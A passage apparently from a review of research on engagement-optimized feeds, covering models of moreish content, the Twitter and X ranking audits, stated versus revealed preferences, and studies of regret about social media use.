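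They prove that if the feed with the longest sessions gives users less value than the best available feed, then the longest-session feed must either be more moreish than the best one, or have a longer span and less value per item. The second case can occur even when the user has no impulsive self. Suppose someone wants to fix a dripping tap. A short set of tutorials with v = 1.5 and q = 0.9 gives her a value of 5 over 10 items, while a padded series with v = 1.2 and q = 0.95 gives her a value of 4 over 20 items. With the padded series, she watches twice as much and gets less value without ever acting against her own judgment, so tools that help people control their impulses would not help her.

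Maximizing engagement is nearly harmless when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If p never exceeds α and v always stays within β of some typical value v₀, the user loses less than

2β × T + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where T is the session length on the best feed. With α = 0.05, β = 0.02, v₀ = 1.5 and T = 10, the loss is at most 0.48. But if values can differ from the typical one by 0.1, the limit rises to about 2.1, because a small shortfall on every item adds up over a session. Few general-purpose feeds are likely to be so uniform.

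### Evidence beyond session length

A platform can survey people after their sessions and check whether longer sessions get better ratings. In the model, this depends mainly on whether q is greater than p. If it is, long sessions are mostly long because the user kept wanting more, and beyond some length, value rises as sessions get longer. If p is greater than q, they are mostly long because the user kept going after wanting to stop, and beyond some length, value falls. Ratings that rise with session length and then fall suggest that the content is valuable but very moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues say the platform might then help people limit their use.

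A feed can pass this check even after it has got much worse. For the user with q = 0.9 and p = 0.8, the formula gives an average value of −0.3 for sessions of 10 items, 1.1 for sessions of 20 and 4.4 for sessions of 30. Her longest sessions have the highest average value, even though moreishness has cut her overall average from 5 to 1. A platform should therefore also compare survey answers between randomly chosen groups of users with and without a given change. If the change lengthens sessions and lowers ratings, it has probably made the feed worse.

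The platform could also ask people how long they meant to stay. If this user says 10 items and the log shows 14, the overrun is 4, and solving p/(1 − p) = 4 gives p = 0.8. The overrun is useful for diagnosis but is a poor target, because someone who never opens the app has no overrun, and the best feed in the mixed case above has an overrun of one item.

Whether users visit is a further clue, because the forward-looking self controls that decision. Suppose half the users have alternatives worth 1 and the other half have alternatives worth 0.9. At p = 5/6, everybody visits and sessions average 15 items. At p = 0.85, the users with the better alternatives quit, and the rest average 15.7 items. A team that tracks only average session length would report an improvement, even though the service has lost half its users.

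Return visits are harder to interpret. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that on one platform, the median return came about 2.7 hours sooner after sessions longer than 20 minutes than after shorter ones. This is reassuring if the forward-looking self decides when to come back. But the comparison is observational, and heavy users may both have longer sessions and return sooner. Habit also brings people back, as when someone opens the same app at the bus stop every morning.

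### Autoplay, breaks and the number of choices

In the model, autoplay raises p because the next item starts before the forward-looking self regains control. The effect is larger when p is already high: raising p from 0 to 0.1 adds about 0.1 items to the average session, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 1.7. So if autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. On a policy page, The Hamilton Project describes distinguishing addictive design features from merely engaging ones as a key challenge, and this comparison is one way to start. It relies on the designer's assumption that autoplay acts mainly on impulse, but some people may like autoplay because it saves them from reaching for the remote.

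Kleinberg and colleagues treat a suggested break as an item with low value, low moreishness and high span, since seeing a break doesn't satisfy anyone's wish for content. Suppose that one slot in ten is a break that takes as long as an ordinary item, has no value and never pulls the user onward. On the starting feed, with p = 0, she still gets her ten wanted items but also sits through 1.1 breaks on average, so her value falls from 5 to 3.9. On the feed with p = 5/6, the breaks again subtract 1.1, but they shorten the overrun from 5 items to 3.3, so her value rises from 0 to about 0.6. (The paper's shortcut of averaging the parameters of breaks and content gives 0.9, which is a little high because it allows for her having had enough right after a break, when nothing is pulling her onward.) If many people leave as soon as a break appears, that is evidence that the feed was holding them by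 impulse.

Links shared through other apps, by contrast, bring users to an item without giving them a chance to consider their long-term interests and decline the visit. Content that gets most of its traffic this way may therefore be especially moreish.

A menu of videos interrupts impulsive viewing because, unlike a single stream, it makes the user choose. But each thumbnail is also another chance to tempt the user into watching on impulse. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41% with five thumbnails and 65% with ten. A designer who picks the menu size that maximizes engagement will therefore often show too many options.

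The paper also has an opposite example, in which a team that maximized viewing would show too few choices. The user wants exactly one video, her alternative is worth 1, and each video is worth either 1.011 or 1.05 with equal chance. Each thumbnail has a 1% chance of triggering impulsive viewing. When the page shows one video, she expects to watch 0.0101 videos more than she wants. That is slightly less than the 0.011 she would gain from the weaker video, so she watches either one. With two videos, the expected overrun rises to 0.0203, so she leaves without watching if both are weak, which happens about a quarter of the time. Her average viewing falls from 1.01 videos to 0.77, but her value rises from 0.020 to 0.022 because she more often finds a good video.

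### How far the assumptions hold

In the model, only what the forward-looking self values counts, so every item in the overrun is a pure loss. *Quantity Limits on Addictive Goods* (2024) raises the question of whether the pleasure of giving in to temptation should count toward a person's well-being. If each of the four extra items at p = 0.8 gave a pleasure worth 0.5 that ought to count, the session would be worth 3 instead of 1. If the pleasure were worth 1, there would be no net loss from the overrun. We can't tell from the model how much such pleasure should count, but the example shows that anyone who calls long sessions harmful has taken a position on this.

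A more fragile assumption is that the user predicts her own lapses. It guarantees that S never falls below zero, since she would otherwise stay away. Suppose she believes p is 0.5 when it is 0.9. She expects a session worth 4, stays for 19 items and ends up with −4. The feed gets its longest sessions yet, and she doesn't quit until she learns from experience. *Digital Addiction*, an experimental working paper, reports evidence that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (2026) finds a similar result in a model of consumer contracts, where customers who foresee their own inconsistency end up with zero and those who don't end up below zero.

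Some recent data give a rough check on this assumption. Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026) quotes an abstract by Renjie Bao, a Princeton economist, who estimates that paying users of a U.S. short-drama app watch 82.1% more than they intended. If the extra episodes are worth nothing, a user who foresaw this would open the app only if v − W were at least 0.821W. The episodes she wanted would then have to be worth at least 1.82 times her alternative, whatever the value of q, even before subtracting what she pays for them. Some dramas may be that good, but it seems at least as likely that many viewers underestimate how long they will stay, or that they get some value from the extra episodes.

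Bao's results also bear on the assumption that each item's pull is independent of the one before. He estimates that temptation lasts 11.2 minutes on average, while an episode lasts about one minute, so each new episode renews a temptation that has not yet worn off. In his simulations of changes to the app, larger decision units, default limits and breaks all improve users' long-run welfare. The result on breaks supports what Kleinberg and colleagues infer, though for a somewhat different reason.

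Other research finds that the appeal of content fades during use. According to *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026), similarity between videos is a main cause of fatigue. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models a user whose interest declines over extended use, so a well-timed break can increase engagement in the long run. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user eventually has enough within a session, but nothing carries over to the next one. They hold the user's tastes fixed and say future models should include habit formation. They focus mainly on how long people stay, while *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) focuses on which items people choose.

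### When the platform profits from attention

Unlike the well-intentioned platform in the two-self model, the platform in *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) earns money from attention and can make its service more addictive. In their model, greater addictiveness lowers what a user gets from joining but makes each further minute more attractive after she joins. They motivate this with a similar split between a long-run self, who decides whether to join, and short-run selves, who decide how much time to spend.

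One of their examples can be worked by hand. A user who spends attention a on a service of addictiveness d gets value 1 − e^−(a − d), minus 0.5a for the attention she spends. At d = 0 she spends 0.69 and her net value is 0.153. At d = 0.307 she spends 1.0 and her net value is zero. If she has that much attention to give, a monopolist will set d at 0.307, because she would leave if it were any higher.

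The well-meaning platform that maximized session length also left the user with zero value. It would change its approach if it understood her better, whereas a profit-seeking monopolist would use the same knowledge to find her limit more precisely. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors* presents its simulator as a way to reduce addiction, but adds that platforms could also use it to retain adult users without burning them out.

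Competition helps when users have plenty of attention to spare, because they can threaten to leave for a rival, but it can make things worse when attention is scarce. Suppose the user in this example has only 0.6 units of attention to give. A monopolist gets all of it at d = 0 and has no reason to degrade the service, so her net value is 0.151. Two competing platforms, each trying to take time from the other, both raise addictiveness to about 0.07, and her net value falls to 0.112.

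A legal cap on total use can help for the same reason. If the law limited her to 0.69, a monopolist would gain nothing from addictiveness and would set it to zero. With several platforms, a cap can reduce addictiveness but not eliminate it, because they still compete over how she divides her time. Voluntary caps don't work in this model, since one person's limit doesn't change how a platform designs its service. Charging a fixed price instead of selling attention removes the motive for addictiveness, but a monopolist would then set the price high enough to take all of her 0.153.

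The more recent *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models a dominant platform competing with a weaker one when some users ignore the harmful effects of content. In this model, the outcome that is best for users never arises. Users who leave the dominant platform can make matters worse, because both platforms may respond by showing more harmful content. *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) concludes that weakening the dominant platform cannot raise users' welfare if a large share of them ignore harm. Efforts to make users aware of the harm would have to come first, or at least at the same time.

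Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, extends the two-self model to users who try to steer their feeds. The forward-looking self decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self decides for how long. Suppose a tempting item holds a user for ten minutes and a more rewarding one for four. If she always accepts both, an engagement-maximizing algorithm will favor the tempting kind. To change this, she must accept tempting items less than 40% of the time (4 ÷ 10) and give up the enjoyment she would have had from the ones she skips. This is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead; otherwise, the algorithm shapes her behavior instead. Shirali finds that letting her signal disinterest through an action that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, can considerably reduce the foresight she needs.

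## Comparing what people engage with and what they say they want

Session length covers a whole visit, so it can't show whether the feed picked the right posts. A more direct test is to ask users about the posts the ranker chose and the posts a simpler feed would have shown, and compare the answers. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this for Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A later study compared the values that X's feed promotes with the values its users hold. Both suggest that engagement is the least reliable guide to what people want when they are angry or arguing.

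### Asking about posts one at a time

A researcher copies the top posts from a user's ranked feed, say ten, and at the same moment collects ten from a baseline, a feed the user could have had without the ranker. The user sees all twenty in random order and answers the same question about each. The ranker's effect for that user is the average answer for the ranked posts minus the average answer for the baseline posts. The researcher then averages this effect over several hundred people. Because everyone rates both sets, people who like nearly everything don't distort the result.

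Suppose each post scores 1 if a user says she wants posts like it, 0 if she is indifferent and −1 if she says she doesn't want them. She wants seven of the ten posts the ranker chose and rejects two, so their average score is (7 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.5. She wants six of the ten baseline posts and rejects one, which also gives 0.5. The averages are equal even though the ranker showed her more posts she wanted and more she didn't. A careful study therefore reports the shares of wanted and unwanted posts as well as the average.

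The usual baseline is a chronological feed of the latest posts from the accounts a user follows. If the ranked feed is angrier than this one, the user's choice of accounts can't be the whole explanation. But a chronological feed is easy to improve on, because accounts that post constantly fill it up. In the feeds that Milli and colleagues collected, the news agency Reuters had 532 posts in the chronological versions and only 14 in the ranked ones. Users could prefer a ranked feed partly because it shows fewer headlines. A random sample of the posts the ranker chose from would be a better baseline for isolating the effect of ranking, but outsiders can't draw one. The ranker also influences the chronological feed, since people tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them. Over the years, this could make the two feeds more alike and hide part of the ranker's effect.

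Survey results depend on how the question is worded. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read certain news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They trained one model on each set of answers, then used the models to recommend a single article to each of several thousand new participants. Among the 2,504 people for whom the two models disagreed, 52% of those shown the "actual" model's pick chose to read it, compared with 40% of those shown the "ideal" model's pick. Both models were trained on stated preferences, so asking people what they "actually" want may largely reproduce the engagement data that the survey is supposed to check.

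Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to be shown tweets like a given one when they use Twitter. The question concerns future posts of the same kind, which suits a ranker choosing what to show next. It doesn't prompt users to think about their ideals, but answering it requires them to stop and decide, which scrolling doesn't.

### The Twitter audit of February 2023

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 US Twitter users through a crowd-working site and collected data between February 11 and 27, 2023, a few weeks before Twitter published its code. Each user installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their ranked feed while hiding them, and the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users could take part up to four times, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds.

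For every tweet, users rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered the tweet political, they judged which way it leaned, whether it expressed hostility towards the other side, and whether it made them think better or worse of each side. The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

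Tweets in the ranked feed expressed considerably more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD) overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets. Hostility towards the other political side was 0.24 SD higher. Milli and colleagues report that 62% of the political tweets in the ranked feed expressed at least some anger, against 52% in the chronological feed, and that 44% expressed hostility, against 37%. The ranked feed also made readers think worse of their political opponents (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better of their own side (by 0.08 SD). Readers felt angrier but also somewhat happier, and the researchers had expected only the increase in happiness.

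Users nevertheless wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones. The difference was 0.06 SD, or 0.023 on the scale from −1 to 1. That is as if one tweet in 43 had moved up a step, for instance from "indifferent" to "yes." For political tweets the result went the other way, by 0.18 SD, as if one tweet in 15 had moved down a step. The shares show where the difference lies:

| | Chronological | Ranked |
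|---|---|---|
| All tweets: wanted | 63% | 65% |
| All tweets: unwanted | 13% | 13% |
| Political tweets: wanted | 60% | 56% |
| Political tweets: unwanted | 16% | 22% |

Most of the political tweets that Twitter's ranker selected were ones people said they wanted, but the ranker raised the unwanted share by about a third. Overall, people preferred the ranked tweets only slightly, which is disappointing for a system that personalizes every feed. Twitter's own randomized tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the service. If time spent were a good measure of what people want, one would expect a clearer preference for the ranked tweets.

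The results call for caution because the sample was young and mostly left-leaning, and answering questions about twenty tweets is tiring. The researchers dropped people who failed attention checks, but that doesn't rule out fatigue. The audit also compared users' answers with the ranker's choices and did not record which tweets they would have clicked on. It therefore tests how well a feed built on predicted engagement serves people's stated preferences, and is only indirect evidence about the users' own behavior.

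The figures describe Twitter's feed in early 2023 and can't simply be applied to the current one, because X has changed its ranking weights several times since. Tweets by Elon Musk, who had bought the company a few months earlier, appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds, or about one tweet in twelve, and 151 times in the chronological ones. The news site Platformer alleged at the time that Twitter had artificially boosted his posts, which he denied. If it had, some of the difference between the feeds may have come from that boost rather than from ranking by engagement.

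### Letting the answers set the order

Milli and colleagues then built an alternative feed for each user by pooling the tweets that the user had rated, sorting them by the user's own answers and keeping the top ten, breaking ties at random. This was an exploratory analysis outside the registered plan, and nobody used the resulting feeds. The table gives the differences from the chronological feed, in SD. The last column shows a variant explained below.

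| | Twitter's ranking | Ranking by users' answers | Same, with hostile tweets losing ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Hostility towards the other side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Wanted, all tweets | +0.06 | +1.11 | +1.12 |
| Wanted, political tweets | −0.18 | +0.79 | +0.81 |

The gains in the last two rows are large because sorting tweets by people's answers is bound to produce the ones they said they wanted, but they are still useful as a ceiling. Twitter's ranking achieved about 6% of the improvement possible from the same small pool (0.023 out of 0.396 on the original scale). That leaves a lot of room for improvement, even though no real system could reach the ceiling, because it would need to know people's answers before asking.

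The first two rows are more informative because the method didn't guarantee those results. Ranking by users' answers removed most of the extra anger and hostility, which suggests that people didn't want them, even from accounts they chose to follow.

But the new order also contained a larger share of political tweets from the user's own side, and a smaller share from the other side, than either of the real feeds, which may be less welcome. The drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the user's own side, as attacks on the user's opponents made up 34% of political tweets under Twitter's ranking and 33% under the users' answers. In an earlier version of the paper, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, tweets from the other side rose from 11% of political tweets in the chronological feed to 16% under Twitter's ranking, while tweets from the user's own side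 rose only from 48% to 50%. Twitter's ranking had, if anything, reduced this kind of sorting. A feed built on stated preference might well lose some of this exposure to the other side, though much of it seems to have consisted of tweets that people found hostile.

The Facebook audit in *The Inversion Problem* found the opposite pattern, with quick reactions favoring people's own race and survey answers not doing so. Milli and colleagues suggest that favoring one's own political side is partly deliberate, so asking people to think won't remove it. That seems plausible, since many people will defend their politics on reflection but few will defend preferring friends of their own race.

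The third column shows that part of the problem is easy to fix. Milli and colleagues subtracted half a point from any tweet that expressed hostility towards the other side. This penalty is too small to push a "yes" below an "indifferent", so it only changes the order among tweets with the same answer. Even so, attacks on the user's opponents fell from 33% of political tweets to 17%, and users' satisfaction stayed the same. The likely reason is that a three-point scale produces many ties. On average, the two feeds shared 2.35 tweets, which leaves a pool of nearly 18, and users wanted about 64% of tweets, or roughly 11. Since a feed has only ten places, users' answers alone can't determine which of those 11 appear. A finer scale would produce fewer ties, so such a rule would have less effect.

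The pool is also the main weakness of this test, because Twitter's ranker had already chosen about half of the tweets in it. Milli and colleagues point out that users might welcome civil posts from the other side, but that the pool may have contained few of them. A platform also can't ask people about every post, so it has to predict their answers from a small sample, as Meta does with its in-feed surveys.

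### Outrage read as interest

The Twitter audit showed that the ranker promoted hostile tweets, but not why. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation in how people reply. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 US users of X, matching the sample to national quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each participant's values were ranked using a survey based on a standard psychological list of 19 values, such as caring, tradition and personal security. A browser extension collected posts from each participant's Following feed, which shows accounts the person follows, and from the ranked For You feed. The researchers trained a language model on human judgments to label the values each post expressed.

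The researchers could then estimate which values made a followed account's post more likely to reach the For You feed. X's ranker favored posts that expressed conformity to rules, tradition and the security of society, and was less likely to show posts that expressed caring, dependability and concern for nature.

Epstein and colleagues compared these results with people's own values using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, −1 when they are in reverse order, and 0 when they are unrelated. The posts from followed accounts matched people's values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. The values that the ranker amplified had an average correlation of −0.15 with people's own. So on average, people had chosen accounts that suited their values, but the ranker amplified the posts from those accounts that suited them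 less.

The average hides a large difference between Democrats and Republicans:

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranker amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The same, in a replication | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Values users thought it amplified | +0.03 | +0.16 |
| Posts they liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

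For Republicans, the correlation was close to zero in both the original study and the replication, and its sign changed between them, so the claim that X's feed works against its users' values holds only for Democrats. Both groups also overestimated how well the feed matched their values, so user complaints may be a poor way to detect this kind of mismatch.

The last three rows suggest that replies are a cause. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fit their values, but the posts they replied to fit much less well, and those Democrats replied to slightly contradicted their values. Replies were only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but the examples of the vegetable garden and the sneer at cyclists showed that replies can decide a ranking even when they are rare. Epstein and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which a Democrat argues with a post, the ranker counts the reply as interest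 and shows more posts like it, and some of those draw further replies.

This is a reasonable explanation, but it is based on little data. The researchers recorded 961 acts of engagement by 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the finding about replies is based on about 65 of them, divided between two parties. The researchers also didn't change anyone's replies to see whether the feed would change in response. If X promoted posts about tradition and security to all its users, Democrats could have got a poorer match without arguing with anyone. Epstein and colleagues call for a larger causal test.

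The best support for the explanation comes from the company. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, acknowledged that its reply predictor was the largest source of ragebait and claimed that the extra weight on friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He gave no figures, but he was in a position to know, and his admission about the reply predictor was unflattering to X.

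Some accounts of the study go further than the paper. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* reports that people engage more with posts they disagree with than with posts they agree with. In the paper, likes and reposts made up 93% of the engagement, and both went to posts that fit people's values. The article also leaves out the difference between the parties. The paper's figures suggest keeping likes and reposts and being much more careful with replies, but a designer who relied on the article might conclude that all engagement is misleading.

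It is also a step from a person's values to the posts they want. Someone who puts caring at the top of the list may want to read about a cruel policy in order to oppose it, and someone who cares little for tradition may enjoy videos of old village festivals. Epstein and colleagues measured whether posts expressed what people value in life, while Milli and colleagues asked whether people wanted the posts. That the two methods point in a similar direction is encouraging, but a negative correlation in the second study doesn't mean that users would have rejected the posts. (*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, a 2025 paper, tests feeds that users re-rank by values they choose themselves.)

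### Choosing a feed for someone else

People answering any of these surveys may describe the reader they would like to be. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to avoid this by having people choose for somebody else. They first gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. The participants then divided ten coins among eight new posts of the same kinds, according to how much of each they would like in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources, but their reactions in the mock feed showed no such preference.

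The researchers then interviewed 20 people who had reacted to low-quality news while giving it at most one coin. Each chose one of three invented users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative), discussed what that person's feed should be like, and built it from 15 posts, leaving out any they thought didn't belong. These feeds differed from one sorted by total engagement more than randomly ordered feeds did, and they put more trustworthy sources near the top.

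These 20 people can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers selected them for having one. The cutoff was also generous. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts is 1.25 each, so a person who gave a dubious post one coin may not have particularly objected to it. People may also have reacted to posts partly because the one-minute exercise called for reactions.

The interviews are more useful on politics. The feeds people built were about as politically mixed as the feed sorted by engagement, and participants said they wanted that variety. Milli and colleagues found the opposite when people judged tweets for themselves. Some of the difference may arise because Kim and colleagues deliberately balanced the pool of posts, but people may also apply higher standards when choosing for others. If so, the method gives people one less reason to flatter themselves, but it measures what they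 think someone else should see rather than what they want.

### Which side of the gap is right

In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued against inferring what people want from what they choose. He objected that economists use a single preference ranking to describe what a person chooses, what is good for them and what they think should be done, although these can differ. People sometimes act from what he called commitment, doing something because they think it right even if it makes them no better off. He thought describing a person properly would require several rankings, including a ranking of the rankings themselves.

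The woman who rebuts a lie about her town fits Sen's description, since she replies out of commitment to the truth. If she tells a survey she doesn't want such posts, her answer doesn't conflict with her behavior. A platform can therefore interpret her reply better, and stop treating it as a request for more such posts, without deciding whether stated or revealed preference has more authority.

Temptation is a harder case because the behavior and the survey answer conflict. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, analyzes it using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires (for things) and second-order desires (about what to want). An addict may want the drug and also want not to want it. On Frankfurt's view, people act as themselves when they act on the desire they endorse, and are in a sense estranged from themselves when they give in to the other. Brown argues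 that recommenders frustrate second-order desires because they learn from behavior that carries little information about them. If so, the survey answer should take precedence over the click, at least when it expresses a desire that the person has thought about and endorses.

Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices over their survey answers, partly because answers often fail to predict what people do and partly because people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. In the Twitter audit, however, users rejected attacks on their own side but still accepted attacks on their opponents, which would be surprising if they mainly wanted to seem fair-minded. Social pressure may have affected their answers in other ways, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the feed and users' survey answers.

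Asking users what they want may also create the preference. Brown cites psychological evidence that people form some preferences only when someone asks, and gives the example of a lawyer who discovers that she wants to paint after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practicing law. The wish could still be hers, and it may be the start of a better life. But a user who has half a second to decide whether they want "posts like this" may be making up an answer they will forget by the next post. Asking again a week later would be a simple check. If the answers change as much as the clicks do, there is no special reason to treat them as judgments.

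The feed may also influence users' survey answers. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned active US users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement and moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction. If a few weeks of ranking can change opinions, a survey of long-time users partly measures the ranker's effect on them. A platform could reduce this problem by also surveying new users, or people who have spent some time on a chronological feed.

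The objection from paternalism is that a platform should not overrule what people choose. A man who reads celebrity gossip every night is an adult, and a feed that gives him pension advice because of an answer he once gave in a survey seems presumptuous. Khambatta and colleagues reply that a model of ideal preferences learns each person's own ideals, so no official or engineer has to decide what is good for everybody. This answers much of the objection, but somebody still has to write the question, and in their experiment changing "actually" to "ideally" was enough to change the recommendation. The designers of an engagement-trained feed also make such choices when they decide which of the man's actions count and by how much. Letting him see and correct what the platform has inferred would be more respectful.

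Khambatta and colleagues also had everyone read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it, then asked what they thought of it. On a seven-point scale, readers of the "actual" picks reported more enjoyment (4.02 versus 3.52). Readers of the "ideal" picks felt the article had left them better off (3.91 versus 3.20) and their time had been better spent (4.26 versus 3.87). They were also willing to pay more for the service and were slightly more inclined to use it again.

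These later judgments favor the "ideal" picks by the standard of reflective value, and they carry more weight than answers given in advance because people had now read the article. But people also enjoyed the "ideal" picks less, and that loss was about two-thirds as large as the gain in feeling better off. Someone who opens an app after a long day may reasonably prefer the enjoyment, so even a platform that relied entirely on stated preferences would have to find out what a person wants from each visit. The experiment covered a single article, and people's judgments of a whole session may differ.

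## Measuring regret after use

Ratings of single posts and articles can't capture the common complaint that a whole evening was wasted. Kleinberg and colleagues open their paper by observing that many users seem to regret the time they spend on platforms. Regret is a feeling, but it also involves a judgment that something else the person could have done would have been better. That makes it natural evidence of compulsive use. But reported regret depends on both the posts and the alternative, and the feed doesn't control the alternative.

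### Prompts, logs, diaries and volunteered reports

Researchers often ask about regret with a prompt that appears on the phone just after the user closes an app. The session is fresh in memory, but the prompt misses any regret that begins the next morning. Also, if temptation takes minutes to fade, as Bao estimated for a short-drama app, someone who answers right away may still be under its influence. And frequent prompts can change the behavior they are meant to measure, because someone asked ten times a day whether they regret using Instagram may start using it less.

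A log records which app or feature was open and for how long. It can't show regret by itself, but combined with a question about regret, it can show what the person was doing when they came to regret their use. It also reduces reliance on people's memory of their use. *In my defense, only three hours on Instagram* (2025) compares college students' estimates of their digital use with the actual figures and examines what explains the differences.

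In diary studies, people answer at the end of the day, when they have had time to reflect but have forgotten a good deal. Their mood that evening may affect every entry.

In 2021 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, published a collection of YouTube videos that volunteers regretted watching. Such a collection can include videos that a panel of twenty students would never come across, but it is a poor guide to how common regret is, because people who sign up to report regrets probably have more of them. Counting reports can also mislead about the cause. Suppose volunteers watched 8,000 videos that YouTube recommended and reported regretting 700, and watched 2,000 that they found by searching and reported regretting 300. More of the reports involve recommended videos, but the volunteers regretted only about 9% of those, compared with 15% of the videos they found by searching.

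### Which parts of an app people regret

In *Reflect, not Regret*, Cho, Choi and colleagues (2021) spent a week tracking how 29 Android users in Korea, mostly undergraduates, used Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and the messaging app KakaoTalk. Their software logged which feature was on screen, such as search or direct messages. After some sessions, it showed users a timeline of the features they had just used and asked them to tap any they regretted. The prompt disappeared after five minutes.

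Participants answered 4,069 prompts and regretted using at least one feature in 26.5% of the sessions covered. The researchers deliberately balanced their sample across short, medium and long sessions, so this figure isn't the share of all sessions that people regret. In 60% of the regretted sessions, people regretted only some of what they had done, so a rating of the whole session would have combined the parts they regretted with the parts they didn't. Instagram had the highest share of sessions with some regret, at 41.9%, and KakaoTalk had the lowest, at 18.1%.

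The study can also be used to check whether people regret recommended content more than content they sought out or subscribed to. The table gives the odds of regretting each recommended feature relative to another feature of the same app. (A caption in the paper reads the underlying estimates as multiples, but they come from a logistic regression and match the raw regret rates only as log-odds, so they are converted here.)

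| App | Recommended feature | Compared with | Relative odds of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Suggested posts | Posts from followed accounts | 2.6 |
| YouTube | Home page | Search | 2.5 |
| YouTube | Home page | Subscriptions | 1.05 (no clear difference) |
| Facebook | Video feed | News feed | 1.4 (no clear difference) |
| KakaoTalk | News | Chat | 17 |

For a typical participant, the Instagram figure means the chance of regret rises from about 14% for followed accounts to 30% for suggested posts. The KakaoTalk figure is much larger, but it compares reading news with talking to friends, so the difference may have little to do with recommendation. On YouTube, people were less likely to regret searching than browsing the home page, but about as likely to regret viewing their subscriptions. The software also couldn't detect whether a video they went on to watch had come from search,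 a subscription or a recommendation. The evidence that people regret recommended content more therefore comes mainly from Instagram.

In interviews, participants said they regretted habitual checking when they did it repeatedly and found nothing new. One had reopened Facebook's feed about five minutes after last looking at it. Another also opened it out of habit, but didn't regret it when she learned something from the news there. In the regretted sessions, people viewed feeds of followed accounts mostly near the start. After ten minutes, they mostly viewed recommended posts and videos, watching "just a bit more."

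Two other early studies measured something close to regret. Lukoff and colleagues (2018) asked how meaningful people found their phone use. According to *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026), the study covered 86,402 sessions and found that session length did not predict how meaningful a session felt. Meaningfulness depended instead on whether the person had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit, and passive browsing of social media rated lowest. A 2021 study led by Lukoff looked at people's sense of control on YouTube. Cho and colleagues report that it found autoplay and recommendations weakened this sense, while search and playlists supported it. Feeling out of control differs from regret, but the two studies point to the same features.

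Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, asked 17 US adults why they were opening an app at the moment they opened it, a question the Cho study lacked. Their software then took a screenshot every five seconds. At eight each evening, participants looked through the day's screenshots and rated their regret about each session from 1 to 7. A language model sorted 34,313 of the screenshots by activity, and its labels matched those of human coders 79% of the time.

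Participants most regretted sessions they had started with no specific goal, followed by sessions they had started in order to browse social media. The activities they most regretted were viewing recommended content and reading comments. One participant explained that she was more likely to regret reading comments on political topics because so many were obnoxious. Her reaction fits the evidence that a ranker can mistake involvement in an argument for interest, though the study did not separate angry comments from friendly ones.

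Guo and colleagues also tested a popular explanation of regret, that people open an app to message a friend and get sidetracked by the feed. This happened in 90 of the 136 sessions that people began in order to communicate, but average regret was only slightly higher in those sessions (3.02) than when people only communicated (2.87). It was 3.95 when people had meant to browse from the start. Perhaps people who had sent their message felt the visit was worthwhile whatever came after it. If so, a rating of the whole session can hide regret about the feed.

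### Losing track of time

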